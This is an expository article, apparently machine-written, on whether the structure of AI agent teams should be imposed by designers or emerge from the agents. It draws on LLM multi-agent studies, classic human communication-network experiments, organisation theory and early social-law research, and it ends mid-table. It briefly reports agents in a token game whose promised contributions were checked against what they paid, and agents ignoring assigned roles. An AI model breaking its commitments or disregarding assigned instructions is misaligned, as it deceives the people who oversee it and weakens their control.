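# Imposed and emergent organisation in groups of AI agents

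## What it means for structure to be imposed or to emerge

A group of AI agents is a set of programs that work on a shared task, or in a shared environment, and affect one another's results. Any such group needs some way to settle who does which part of the work, who may overrule whom, and who talks to whom. A designer can settle these things before the work starts, or the agents can settle them as they go. Organisation theorists such as Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon wrote about the same choice in human economies and firms, and engineers now face it each time they combine several AI systems into a team.

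Suppose five agents must write a report about a laptop, using its specifications and customer reviews. A designer could name a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, give each its instructions, and fix the order in which they work. Or the designer could give all five the same task without assigning roles or an order. One agent might then start collecting complaints about the battery, another might see this and start on an outline, and a third might find it had nothing to add and drop out. Either way the team ends up with a division of labour, which is imposed if the designer set it and emergent if the agents arrived at it themselves.

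An *agent* is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. In recent work, agents are usually built on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that has learned to predict text and can follow instructions, reason in words and use tools such as a search engine. *Organisational structure* is the settled pattern of roles, authority, communication links, order of work and rules in a group. Structure is *exogenous*, or imposed, when it comes from outside the group, either from a person or a program the group does not control. It is *endogenous*, or emergent, when the agents form it through their own choices and interaction.

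The terms "endogenous" and "exogenous" come from older research on software agents. Picard, Hübner and colleagues, in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, call a change to an organisation endogenous if the agents who belong to it carry it out, and exogenous if a designer, a user or outside agents do. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, uses the same terms to place the working rules of language-model teams on a range. At one end a coordinator assigns every role, and at the other nobody is in charge.

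"Emergent" is used loosely for endogenous structure, but it can also have a stricter meaning. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) reserves the word for patterns that an observer sees at the level of the whole group and could not have predicted from the members individually. An elected chair would not be emergent in this sense, since everyone knows before the vote that there will be a chair. The chair is still endogenous, because the members chose who it was.

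### The parts of a structure

Few groups are wholly imposed or wholly self-made, because structure has several parts and each can have its own source. Picard and colleagues list the division of tasks, the distribution of roles, the system of authority, the system of communication, and the system of contribution and reward. The order of work, the rules and the shared environment belong on the list too. In the laptop team the parts might look like this:

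| Part | A designer could decide that | The agents could decide that |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | one agent is the analyst throughout | each takes a job after reading the task |
| Authority | the manager may reject a draft | a vote settles whose judgement is final |
| Communication links | the writer hears only from the analyst | anyone may message anyone who seems useful |
| Order of work | research comes before analysis | each starts when it has something to add |
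| Rules | every claim needs a source | they will cite sources, because the others do |
| Incentives | the manager earns extra points | a favour now earns a vote later |
| Shared environment | all five write in one document | the document needs a list of open questions |

The group's *topology* is its pattern of communication links. A *protocol* is the set of rules for when agents act, what they see and how they pass on work, so it usually covers several of these rows. A *convention* is a habit that each member follows because the others do. *Task interdependence* is how far one part of the job needs the results of another, and it limits how freely the group can order the work. For example, reviews must be collected before anyone can analyse them.

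*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a game for language models in which some of the structure is imposed and some emerges. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally, so an agent gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes, while the group gains 0.6. In some versions, the agents hold an election every five rounds to choose a manager, who can spend tokens to punish or reward the others. The experimenters fixed the payoffs, the manager's powers, the election calendar and the voting rule. The agents decided who became manager, what they promised one another and whom the manager punished.

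A changing structure may also be imposed on the agents rather than made by them. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an organisation in which records, write rules and the separation of powers stay fixed while teams, tools and topology change with every task. The proposal is a design with a prototype, and Zhu makes no broad claim about its performance. A workflow program, not an agent, selects the specialists and the topology, so most of the fluid part is as exogenous as the rigid part. Picard and colleagues give a similar example of a football team that changes formation at the thirtieth minute, following a plan set in advance.

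### Source and shape

A structure is *centralised* if decisions pass through one agent and *decentralised* if they are spread over many. These terms describe the structure's shape, not who chose it, although "flat" and "self-organised" often appear together in writing about AI teams.

The laptop example comes from *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026). A hierarchical team and a flat team, each with five agents, wrote reports on the same 43 gaming laptops. In the hierarchical team, the manager could send work back for revision up to twice per report. In the flat team, the manager passed work along and could only comment. A panel of language models rated the flat team's reports slightly higher for usefulness, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale, with a smaller advantage in clarity. This result is not evidence for letting agents organise themselves,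 because the designers chose the flat team's roles and order of work, and wrote into the manager's instructions that it had no authority to reject anything.

A hierarchy can also come from the members. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents that share a limited resource vote for a leader, whose policy then guides how much everyone harvests. *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tests, makes choosing a leader the whole task. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours in a network, and then each answers whether it is the leader. The group scores 1 if exactly one agent answers yes, and 0 otherwise.

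| | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous** | A designer appoints a manager who can reject work (Agachan and colleagues, hierarchical team) | A designer takes that power away and fixes the sequence of work (Agachan and colleagues, flat team) |
| **Endogenous** | Equals elect a leader (Faulkner and colleagues; Seyedin and colleagues) | Agents pick their own roles at the same time, with nobody in charge (Dochkina, "Shared" protocol) |

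Most comparisons of AI teams stay within the top row of the table, varying shape but not source. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations of agents, including centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, with tools, prompts and computation standardised. It provides good evidence about shape, but because the researchers designed every architecture, it cannot show whether agents left alone would have found a better or worse one. A comparison of Dochkina's coordinator with the Shared protocol runs diagonally across the table, changing both source and shape, so a difference in quality could come from either.

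To learn how a structure's source matters, an experimenter has to keep its shape the same and vary its origin. The two election studies come closest to doing this, and their results conflict. Seyedin and colleagues found that permanent managers appointed by the experimenters were the most effective at securing cooperation, followed by elected managers and then by managers who took turns. Faulkner and colleagues got the best results from elected leaders, and report gains of 55.4% in group welfare and 128.6% in how long the resource lasted.

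The games differ in ways that may explain this. The manager in the token game can punish, while the leader in the harvesting game mostly proposes and persuades. The harvesting elections also had four candidates with different personalities who each drafted a rival policy, whereas a fixed leader had no competitors. Some of the benefit of elections may therefore come from having more policies to choose from.

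### What counts as outside

The definition of exogenous structure leans heavily on the word "outside", and there are cases where the boundary is hard to place.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Dochkina's coordinator is an orchestrator, a language-model agent called Agent 0 that reads the task and assigns the roles. Dochkina classes this arrangement as exogenous. Picard and colleagues would probably class it as endogenous, since they count reorganisation by one particular member as the group's own doing. The arrangement fits what Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues call "weak" self-organisation, in which control is central but internal. Their example is a termite queen, whose scent determines how far away the workers build. "Strong" self-organisation has no central control, internal or external.

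The disagreement is about where the group's boundary lies, and it mostly goes away once we separate the coordinator's post from the decisions made in it. A human designer, who was outside the group, created the post and gave it to Agent 0. Agent 0 then assigned the roles. These assignments were imposed on the workers, but no human wrote them, and Agent 0 would have assigned different roles for a different task. Since the workers have to operate within the structure, it makes sense to call an orchestrator's assignments exogenous to them and to specify that they came from another agent.

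With an *optimiser*, a search program tries out many team designs, scores each on sample tasks and keeps the better ones. No person drew the winning design, and the agents that work under it did not choose it. It is still exogenous, because it was set outside the run, before the agents saw the task. The distinction is less clear when the learning system is also a member of the team. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) describes an organiser, itself a language model, that decides in the middle of a task when to split the work among parallel agents and when to join their results. The paper contrasts this adaptive policy with a fixed, hand-made one. The organiser is an orchestrator with a learned style. Its general habits of dividing work come from training, and so from outside the run, but it decides each particular division itself.

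The most common borderline case is *self-selection* within imposed rules. In Dochkina's "Sequential" protocol, agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out the task. The order is exogenous and the roles are endogenous, and there is no further fact about whether the protocol as a whole is imposed or emergent. Every endogenous structure in a built system depends on some imposed choices, because somebody chose the models, wrote the prompts and set the task. The agents in *AgentsNet*, for example, started without a leader but were instructed to choose one, so they decided only which agent it would be.

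### Whether language-model teams are groups at all

Some computer scientists think it is too early to ask whether structure is imposed or emergent, because most teams of language models barely qualify as groups. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has adopted the vocabulary of multi-agent systems, a research area that dates from the 1980s, without its substance. In that research, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and behaves socially, which means that it reasons about other agents' goals, negotiates with them and enlists their help. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models have the first two abilities. But developers train the models individually to answer users, and cooperation then comes from an orchestrator, a workflow, or pasting one model's output into another's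 prompt.

They also criticise the settings and the evidence. Most environments are text-based and assume that every agent is a language model. Agents usually take turns or run in parallel batches, whereas real concurrent systems have to handle messages that arrive at inconvenient times. The team found only 22 papers that dealt with this, though one list of papers in the field has more than 1,400 entries. Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it, and the rest mostly describe whatever looked interesting.

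Social ability matters less to where structure comes from than it first appears. Ants have no notion of their colony's organisation, yet Picard and colleagues use them as their standard example of organisation that comes from the members. Agents can organise themselves without understanding one another well. La Malfa and colleagues also concede that the opposing view, that simple orchestration is enough for complex work, is respectable.

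The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Five copies of one model may divide a task neatly because they responded to one another, or because their shared training would have led them to much the same pattern without any contact. We can't tell which from the result alone. Formal tests have begun to appear. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports strong statistical evidence of emergence in groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents, but only 3.3% of groups built on another model passed one of the tests. The answer appears to depend on the model, which is a reason to distrust any general claim that language-model agents do or do not self-organise.

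Imposed structure needs checking as well. Picard and colleagues observe that a school may run differently from the way its documents describe. Likewise, a role in a prompt is an instruction that an agent may not follow. In Camel, an early framework that gave two language models fixed roles, the developers noticed the agents swapping roles, repeating useless instructions and getting stuck in endless exchanges.

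### Measures and a checklist

Researchers judge what a group achieved in several ways, and the results need not agree.

- *Quality* is how good the finished work is. For open-ended tasks the grader is often an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output of other models. Dochkina warns that such judges may favour long answers.
- *Speed* is the time to finish, and *cost* is usually a count of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
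- *Errors* include wrong facts, broken code and breaches of rules.
- *Resilience* is how well the group recovers when, for example, an experimenter removes an agent halfway through.
- *Conduct* is how the agents treat one another and the rules. Seyedin and colleagues, for instance, compared what agents promised to pay with what they paid.

In the laptop experiment, the hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens than the flat ones, scored slightly lower on usefulness and clarity, and did equally well on technical accuracy. Hierarchy had no advantage on any of these measures, though in general whether it works depends on which measures a user cares about.

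There is also the possibility that no team was needed. The *single-agent baseline* is the score of one agent that does the same task alone. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, turn it into a ratio:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. A ratio of Φ_M to Φ_S above 1 means that collaboration improved performance beyond what extra computation alone would have achieved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for strong baselines and matched budgets, arguing that beating a single query to a model does not establish collective intelligence.

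The ratio can show whether to use a team, but not how the team should get its structure. If an imposed team and a self-organised team have the same budget, they have the same Φ_S, which cancels out when one Γ is divided by the other. Suppose the imposed team scores 60, the self-organised team 66 and the single agent 70. The self-organised team scores 10% higher than the imposed team, but the sensible choice is still to use the single agent.

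Four questions, then, decide what any comparison of this kind can show:

1. What did someone fix in advance?
2. Who fixed it: a person, an optimiser, or another agent?
3. What did the agents settle for themselves?
4. What else differed between the groups, such as the information they saw, the computation they used, the models or the task?

Published results are most vulnerable to the fourth question. Agachan and colleagues took unusual care to change only one authority link, but their hierarchical manager also read the team's entire shared record after every step, while the flat manager read only the latest piece of work. Their best evidence that revision did the harm is that, on measures such as hedging and variety of vocabulary, the hierarchical writers' first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports. Clarity also fell by 0.14 points with each round of revision, but this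 is weaker evidence because poor drafts may attract more revision.

The gap is larger in the token game. Seyedin and colleagues report that the model Grok cooperated in 16% of cases without a manager and 100% with one, counting any contribution as cooperation. But only the groups with a manager could talk. In a separate experiment without managers, open communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen, the least cooperative model, reached 62% with communication alone and between 56% and 76% with both communication and a manager. Most of the apparent effect of authority could therefore come from communication. The comparison between appointed, elected and rotating managers doesn't have this problem, because all three kinds of group could talk.

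## Human groups: imposed networks and self-made organisation

The token game could not fully separate a manager's authority from the communication that came with it. The experiment in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) separated the two by giving nobody a title or any power over the others and varying only who could write to whom.

He seated five undergraduates at a round table with partitions between them and let them pass written cards through slots. He set up four different networks by blocking some of the slots. In the *circle*, each person could write to two neighbours. The *chain* was a circle with one link missing. In the *wheel*, four people could write only to a fifth, who sat at the hub. The *Y* linked a central member to three others, one of whom was also the fifth person's only contact.

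Each member held a card showing five of six possible symbols, and each card lacked a different one, so exactly one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had solved the puzzle when every member knew the common symbol. Leavitt ran twenty groups, five in each network, and each group solved fifteen puzzles in a session of about fifty minutes.

The minimum number of messages was the same for every network. A group of *n* people needs *n* − 1 messages to bring all the information to one person and another *n* − 1 to send the answer out, so five people need at least 2(*n* − 1) = 8. The circle should have been the fastest network. It could finish in three rounds of messages if everyone passed on what they knew at once, while some of the other networks needed as many as five.

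| Average | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over fifteen trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Times varied so much between groups that Leavitt thought he had not really tested the networks for speed, and only the fastest trials showed a significant difference. The wheel's error figure is misleading, because one group made many errors in its early trials, when its central member mistook the information he received for answers and passed it on. The difference in the number of messages is much clearer, since all five wheel groups reached the minimum of eight and no circle group ever got below sixteen.

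Leavitt had imposed the links but let the members decide how to use them. By the fourth or fifth puzzle, the wheel groups had usually settled on sending everything to the person at the hub, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The Y and chain groups took longer to reach a similar arrangement, and the circle groups never reached one. Asked afterwards who had led the group, 23 of the 25 wheel members named the person at the hub. Circle members who named a leader spread their choices over all five positions.

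Leavitt's explanation was *centrality*. A position's centrality is the sum of the distances between every pair of positions, counting each pair in both directions, divided by the total distance from that position to all the others. In the chain, the distances sum to 40 and the middle member is a total of 6 steps from the other four, so its centrality is 40/6, or about 6.7. A member at the end is 10 steps away and scores 4. Every position in the circle scores 5. The hub of a wheel always has the full set of information first, so the others soon learn to wait for it. In a circle, any member might have the full set first, so the network gives nobody a reason to defer.

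The circle had some advantages. Its members liked their jobs best and corrected 61.4% of their errors, a larger share than in any other network. Leavitt suggested that people at the edge of a network come to see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever answer they receive, while people with two sources of information check one against the other.

### Doing the task and getting organised

Members of a circle can turn it into a chain by agreeing to ignore one link. They can then solve the puzzle in eight messages, so the network cannot explain why they used sixteen or more. They failed to organise and hardly tried to. Over all their puzzles, the five circle groups sent 15 messages about how to work together, compared with 42 in the chain, 42 in the Y and 45 in the wheel. With so few groups, this difference is only suggestive, but 17 of the 25 circle members said afterwards that better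 planning or organisation would have helped.

Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, generalised this by distinguishing a network's effect on how well a group performs its task from its effect on how the group develops an internal structure. They compared the wheel and the circle with an *all-channel* network, in which everyone can write to everyone, and concluded that restricted links slowed groups down mainly by making it harder to find a good way of working. Groups that did find one performed about as well as the wheel groups.

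The wheel leads early largely because its members have less organising to do. A freer group might catch up if it stays together long enough, so comparisons of imposed and emergent structure may depend on how long they run. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. All-channel groups mostly settled on having every member share information with every other, and wheel-like groups on a central organisation. Groups in which each member could reach several others, but not all, appeared completely disorganised even with the extra time.

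### Theories of when each source works

Leavitt's puzzle suits a central collector unusually well, because one person can hold all the relevant facts on a few cards. Friedrich Hayek started from the opposite case when he argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and that the people on the spot can't pass all of it to a planner. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why it is scarce.

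Hayek later distinguished *made order*, which somebody arranges for a purpose, from *spontaneous order*, which arises when people follow general rules while pursuing their own ends. He accepted that people might have written those rules deliberately, and that made order was often best for a limited task. His argument is therefore that the more the right decision depends on facts that only the members have, the less of the structure an outsider can usefully fix.

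Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, who studied Scottish and English firms for *The Management of Innovation* (1961), linked the suitable form of organisation to the pace of change. *Mechanistic* firms, with precise duties and instructions from above, suited stable conditions. *Organic* firms, with fluid roles and more communication between equals, coped better when markets and technology were shifting. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, count this work among the studies of firms that still relied on managerial authority in the end. The finding is mainly about how roles and communication were arranged, not about self-organisation, because managers in organic firms allowed the loose roles and could have tightened them.

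James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) looked instead at how jobs depend on one another. With *pooled* interdependence, each unit contributes separately to the whole, as the branches of a bank do. With *sequential* interdependence, one unit's output is the next one's input, as on an assembly line. With *reciprocal* interdependence, each unit's output is the other's input. For example, an airline's maintenance crews supply its flight operations with usable aircraft, and flight operations return aircraft that need maintenance.

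Thompson matched each kind of interdependence to a method of coordination. Pooled work needs only standard rules, sequential work needs a plan or schedule, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people exchange new information as they go. A designer can write rules and schedules in advance, but by definition cannot write the adjustments. Mutual adjustment also takes the most effort, and Thompson expected organisations to limit that effort by putting reciprocally dependent jobs together in small local groups.

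Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) helps explain why that works. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms, so predicting how a room will change over the long run requires only the average temperature of the others. Likewise, a group of people with a nearly decomposable job can organise itself, and the rest of the organisation needs only a summary of its work.

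Simon also argued that such a structure doesn't need a designer. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and any interruption makes the unfinished piece fall apart. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, a watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go succeeds in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). One who first builds stable units of ten parts succeeds in about 90% of attempts at each unit (0.99¹⁰). Systems made of stable parts are more likely to be finished, so hierarchy in Simon's sense, parts within parts, can evolve without anyone choosing it.

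### When choosing one's own task works

These theories barely cover how groups decide who does which job. *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection* (Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien, 2021) simulates this decision with 50 workers and 50 tasks. Under assignment, a manager tries to fill every vacancy with the best person available. Under self-selection, each worker takes the task they are best at, regardless of what others have chosen. Skills, timing and tasks are the same in both conditions.

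Each worker's skills across the 50 tasks add up to 1. A specialist has most of that on one or two tasks, while a generalist has a little on many. Workers can't change tasks once they have one, the manager can see everyone's skills perfectly, and nobody works harder for having chosen. The group's performance is the sum

π = Σ max{s}

taken over all the tasks that somebody is doing, where max{s} is the skill of the best worker on each task. A task that nobody takes adds nothing, and neither does a second, weaker worker on the same task.

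The results depend on who and what is available when.

| | All workers available at once | Workers arrive one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **All tasks visible at once** | Assignment wins | Self-selection wins if workers are highly specialised and tasks are independent |
| **Tasks appear one at a time** | Assignment wins | The two perform equally |

When all the tasks and workers are visible at once, a manager can compute the best possible matching, which uncoordinated workers will rarely find. If tasks appear one at a time while all the workers are waiting, too many self-selecting workers choose the first task. If both tasks and workers arrive at random, there is nothing to choose between under either method. Self-selection could do better only in the top right cell, where a project has a known list of tasks and people join as they become free.

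Even there, self-selection leaves about 36% of tasks undone, and about a quarter have more than one worker. Assignment by a manager leaves none undone, but only half the workers get the task they are best at. Managers face what Raveendran and colleagues call blocking, in which a worker assigned today may occupy a task that somebody much better could have done tomorrow.

Whether assignment or self-selection works better depends on how specialised the workers are, as a small example shows. Anna, Ben and Carl arrive in that order. Anna and Ben are both best at task 1 and second best at task 2, while Carl is best at task 2 and second best at task 3. A manager gives Anna task 1, Ben task 2 and Carl task 3. If they choose for themselves, Anna and Ben both do task 1, Carl does task 2, and nobody does task 3. For highly specialised workers, typical skills in the model are 0.78 on the best task and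 0.16 on the second best. Assignment then scores 0.78 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.10, and self-selection scores 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.56, because task 1 counts only once. For generalists the skills are 0.14 and 0.10, so assignment scores 0.34 and self-selection 0.28. Leaving a task undone is worthwhile only if the people who would have filled the gap are bad at it.

Moderate errors in judging skill hurt assignment more than self-selection, even when managers and workers are equally error-prone, because a second worker who chooses the same task can make up for a bad match. A surplus of workers helps self-selection by leaving fewer tasks unchosen. Interdependence between tasks hurts it, since one missing task can make others worthless. This need not contradict Thompson, whose most interdependent work relies most on the members, because his workers adjust to one another throughout the job, while the simulated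 workers choose once without consulting anybody.

In the model, self-selection works much better when workers give even a little consideration to what others are doing. If workers simply prefer less crowded tasks, self-selection matches or beats ordinary assignment at every level of specialisation. If they choose the task where they would add most to what is already being done, the share of overstaffed tasks falls from 26% to 12%. Performance is exactly the same when a manager assigns people by that principle instead of letting them choose.

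Raveendran and colleagues offer this theory as hypotheses for experiments, but they find similar patterns in real firms. In reviews of Valve, a video game company where people choose their own projects, employees describe too many people working on safe, successful projects and too few willing to start risky ones. Buurtzorg, a Dutch nursing organisation whose teams divide their own work, had to introduce procedures to share out the administrative jobs that few nurses volunteered for.

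### The tyranny of structurelessness

The simulation has no friendships, and so no way for some members to gain influence over others. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay about the women's liberation movement in the United States, Freeman (1972) described influence gained through friendship as the main problem with groups that refuse formal organisation. She argued that no group can be structureless, because people who spend time together will form some structure. A group can only decide whether to have a formal one as well.

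Freeman argued that without formal rules, power goes to groups of friends, and structurelessness becomes "a way of masking power". The friends talk outside meetings, listen to one another more closely and tend to settle matters among themselves. These elites are rarely conspiracies, and their members may not even know they are running things. But nobody can take away their power because it was never formally given, and newcomers can't learn the rules because officially there are none. Freeman wrote that membership depended on things like background, personality and free time, not competence.

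She acknowledged that unstructured groups sometimes get things done, and found that those that did nearly always met four conditions. The group had a narrow, specific task, such as producing a newspaper, which determined what people needed to do next. It was small and its members were alike. They communicated constantly, which limited the group to about five people, or ten to fifteen in overlapping subgroups. Specialisation was low enough that more than one person could do each job.

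Freeman's last condition is the opposite of the simulation's finding that self-selection needs specialists. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of failure. In the simulation, a group that leaves a task undone loses only that task's value, so it can do well with a third of its jobs unfilled. A newspaper can't appear without a printer, and if only one member can run the press, that member has power over everyone else. Freeman's condition protects a group against both problems. The simulation measures only skill, and its favourable case assumes that tasks are independent.

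Freeman's remedy was a formal structure controlled by the members. She argued that a group should delegate specific tasks democratically, hold the people it chooses accountable, spread authority widely, rotate jobs at a sensible pace, allocate them by ability and interest, and share information and resources. Designers of agent teams have since borrowed from political institutions in a similar spirit.

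The best-known self-managing firms have mostly done something like this. Lee and Edmondson define such firms as ones that radically decentralise authority "in a formal and systematic way" throughout the organisation. At Morning Star, a tomato processor, employees negotiate written agreements with one another about their duties and performance measures, and elected committees settle pay and disputes. Zappos, an online shoe retailer, adopted a ready-made system called Holacracy in 2013. Holacracy replaced managers' power to direct people's work with written roles, which groups could revise at regular meetings. Two years later the average employee had 7.4 roles instead of one.

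Zappos is a mixed case in the sense of the previous section. Another company had written the system, and the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, adopted it because productivity per employee had fallen as the firm grew. The employees decided what the roles within it were. The firm still had a hierarchy after it lost its managers, since some groups' responsibilities included those of smaller groups below them.

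Valve is closer to the kind of group Freeman criticised. According to its handbook for new employees, nobody reports to anybody else, but Lee and Edmondson note that informal status hierarchies significantly influence decisions there. This is what Freeman would have expected, though one firm can't establish a general law. The self-managed firms do show that people can run a sizeable business without ordinary managers, at least if they write a good many rules. It is much less clear whether self-management makes firms more successful. Lee and Edmondson found little evaluative data on the wider group of less bureaucratic firms, and most of the evidence was case studies that could not rule out other explanations.

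### What carries over to AI agents

The simulation's best case for self-selection depends on matches being permanent, which may not hold for AI agents. Raveendran and colleagues made every match permanent because people lose time and practice when they change jobs, and may resent being replaced. Agents can often switch roles freely, and an engineer can start a whole team at once. When roles can be reshuffled freely, the problem becomes the one where everything is available at the same time, and there a manager with good information does better than self-selection. Human workers may also know their own skills better than any manager does, but an orchestrator built on the same model as its workers starts with much the same grounds for judging their abilities as they do.

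Another common argument for letting people choose is that it motivates them, whereas telling them what to do can demotivate them. When Leavitt tried his puzzles on graduate students who felt free to complain, some talked aloud despite strict orders and flipped switches at random, while the man in the most central position remained interested and at ease. Changing the structure can also upset people: Schoenberger reports that when one decentralised organisation imposed more hierarchy to survive the COVID-19 pandemic, some workers saw it as a betrayal. There is no reason to assume that a software agent at the edge of a network gets bored or resentful, so a wheel of agents may avoid much of what made the wheel unpleasant for people. Any advantage of self-selection would then have to come from better matching or better use of information rather than from morale.

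Memory affects how quickly a group can improve. Leavitt's wheel groups needed several puzzles to settle into a routine, and they could do so because everyone remembered the last round. Agents that begin each task with no record of earlier ones have to work out how to organise themselves every time, which favours a structure that someone else has already worked out. A shared log could change this, though the disorganised groups in Shaw and Rothschild's experiment stayed disorganised despite days of experience.

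The largest difference between human groups and groups of AI agents may be how similar their members are. Leavitt thought that in a circle, where the positions are equal, any organisation had to come from differences between the people, and that his students were too alike for this to happen quickly. Copies of one language model can be far more alike than any five students. That may help them understand one another, which is why Freeman wanted homogeneous groups, but it makes the work harder to divide. If all 50 workers in the simulation had the same best task and chose at the same time, they would all do it and leave the other 49 undone. Giving the agents different information, or letting them choose in turn based on what the others have taken, would let them avoid this.

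## Software agents before language models: designed laws and evolved conventions

Agents in a group sometimes need to make the same choice, unlike when they are dividing up a job. Two robots that meet in a warehouse aisle, for example, pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and it hardly matters which. A designer can write the rule before the robots start, or the robots can arrive at one by trial and error. Researchers studied both approaches in the 1990s, using software agents far simpler than language models, and could often prove their results.

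### Laws written in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a project to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots when they wrote *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). Members of the department would program the robots individually. No single programmer could control them all, or would want to reprogram them whenever a robot joined or left. But if the robots had to resolve every conflict as it arose, they might spend all their time negotiating or appealing to a central controller. As a compromise, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a *social law*, a set of prohibitions that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey.

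Each prohibition forbids an action in any state where a given condition holds. The designer picks out *focal states*, which agents may start from or need to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law that forbids too little lets other agents disrupt an agent's plan, while one that forbids too much may leave it no legal plan. For example, banning all movement would prevent robots from colliding, but also from reaching their destinations.

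The main example is a grid of *n* × *n* squares on which *m* robots receive destinations at random times. A robot moves one square per unit of time, except that its first move after a stop takes *c* > 1 units. If the robots can't sense one another, a safe law requires them all to drive round the same circuit without stopping, snaking across the grid row by row and returning along the rightmost column. On a 100 × 100 grid the circuit has 10,000 squares, so a robot has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the square directly behind it.

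Robots that can detect others one square away can follow a better law, which lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the fine one. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. A robot drives to the block that contains its destination, turning only a few times. It enters the block at a fixed point, drives along one row and waits for a set time. Then it takes a shortest route through its destination to a fixed checkpoint. Every robot on this last stretch gets one step closer to the checkpoint with each move, and no two start the stretch at the same time. Two robots are therefore never equally far from the checkpoint, so they can never be on the same square.

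In the table, *t* is the number of steps a trip would take on an empty grid. The times leave out terms that become negligible as the grid grows.

| Law | What robots can sense | Guaranteed time | Trip of 100 squares on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed circuit | nothing | about *n*² | 10,000 |
| One-way streets, with waiting | adjacent squares | *t* + 2*n* | 300 |
| One-way streets, without waiting | adjacent squares | about *ct* | 150 if *c* = 1.5 |
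| The whole grid as one block | nothing | 4*n* | 400 |

Each law suits different robots. Waiting takes time but almost no energy, since a parked robot can switch off its engine. Without the waiting, robots stop and start more often, which is fine if they can accelerate easily. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that better acceleration may be worth more than a sophisticated communication system. The last law is for crowded grids and leaves a robot with several destinations less freedom to plan a good route between them.

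They wrote these laws by hand. Finding a useful law by computer is *NP-complete* in general, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into the problem of finding a law. In the puzzle, the solver gets a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z" and must choose which variables are true so that every clause holds. In the proof, an agent must pass one gate for each clause. At the gate for "x or y or not-z", it can take action x, action y or action not-z, but an action opens the gate only if the law forbids its opposite. A law that lets the agent through every gate therefore also solves the puzzle.

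The problem becomes manageable if agents have few options in each state, the number of focal states is fixed, plans are short, and each plan passes through a predictable sequence of states. If any one of the last three conditions is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again. It is also manageable when an agent's state splits into components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. This resembles Simon's argument about nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact only weakly. Since a designer has to find the law only once, a slow search may be acceptable.

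### Conventions reached by repeated play

Designers can't write every rule in advance. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the example of a factory whose robots have been running for five years when a new kind of part arrives. A robot can assemble it with either of two attachment widgets, but if two robots use different widgets, joining their parts requires a costly conversion. The widgets came on the market two years after the robots did, so the robots' designer could not have written a rule specifying which one to use.

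The paper models this as a *coordination game*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each use option A or option B, and both receive 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. An agent doesn't know who its partner is or how the rest of the group behaves. Under a rule called *highest cumulative reward*, it keeps a running total of what it has earned with each option and switches only if the other option's total is strictly higher.

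Suppose that robots 1 and 2 start with widget A, robots 3 and 4 start with widget B, and all totals start at zero.

| Meeting | Payoff to each | New totals (A, B) | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|---|
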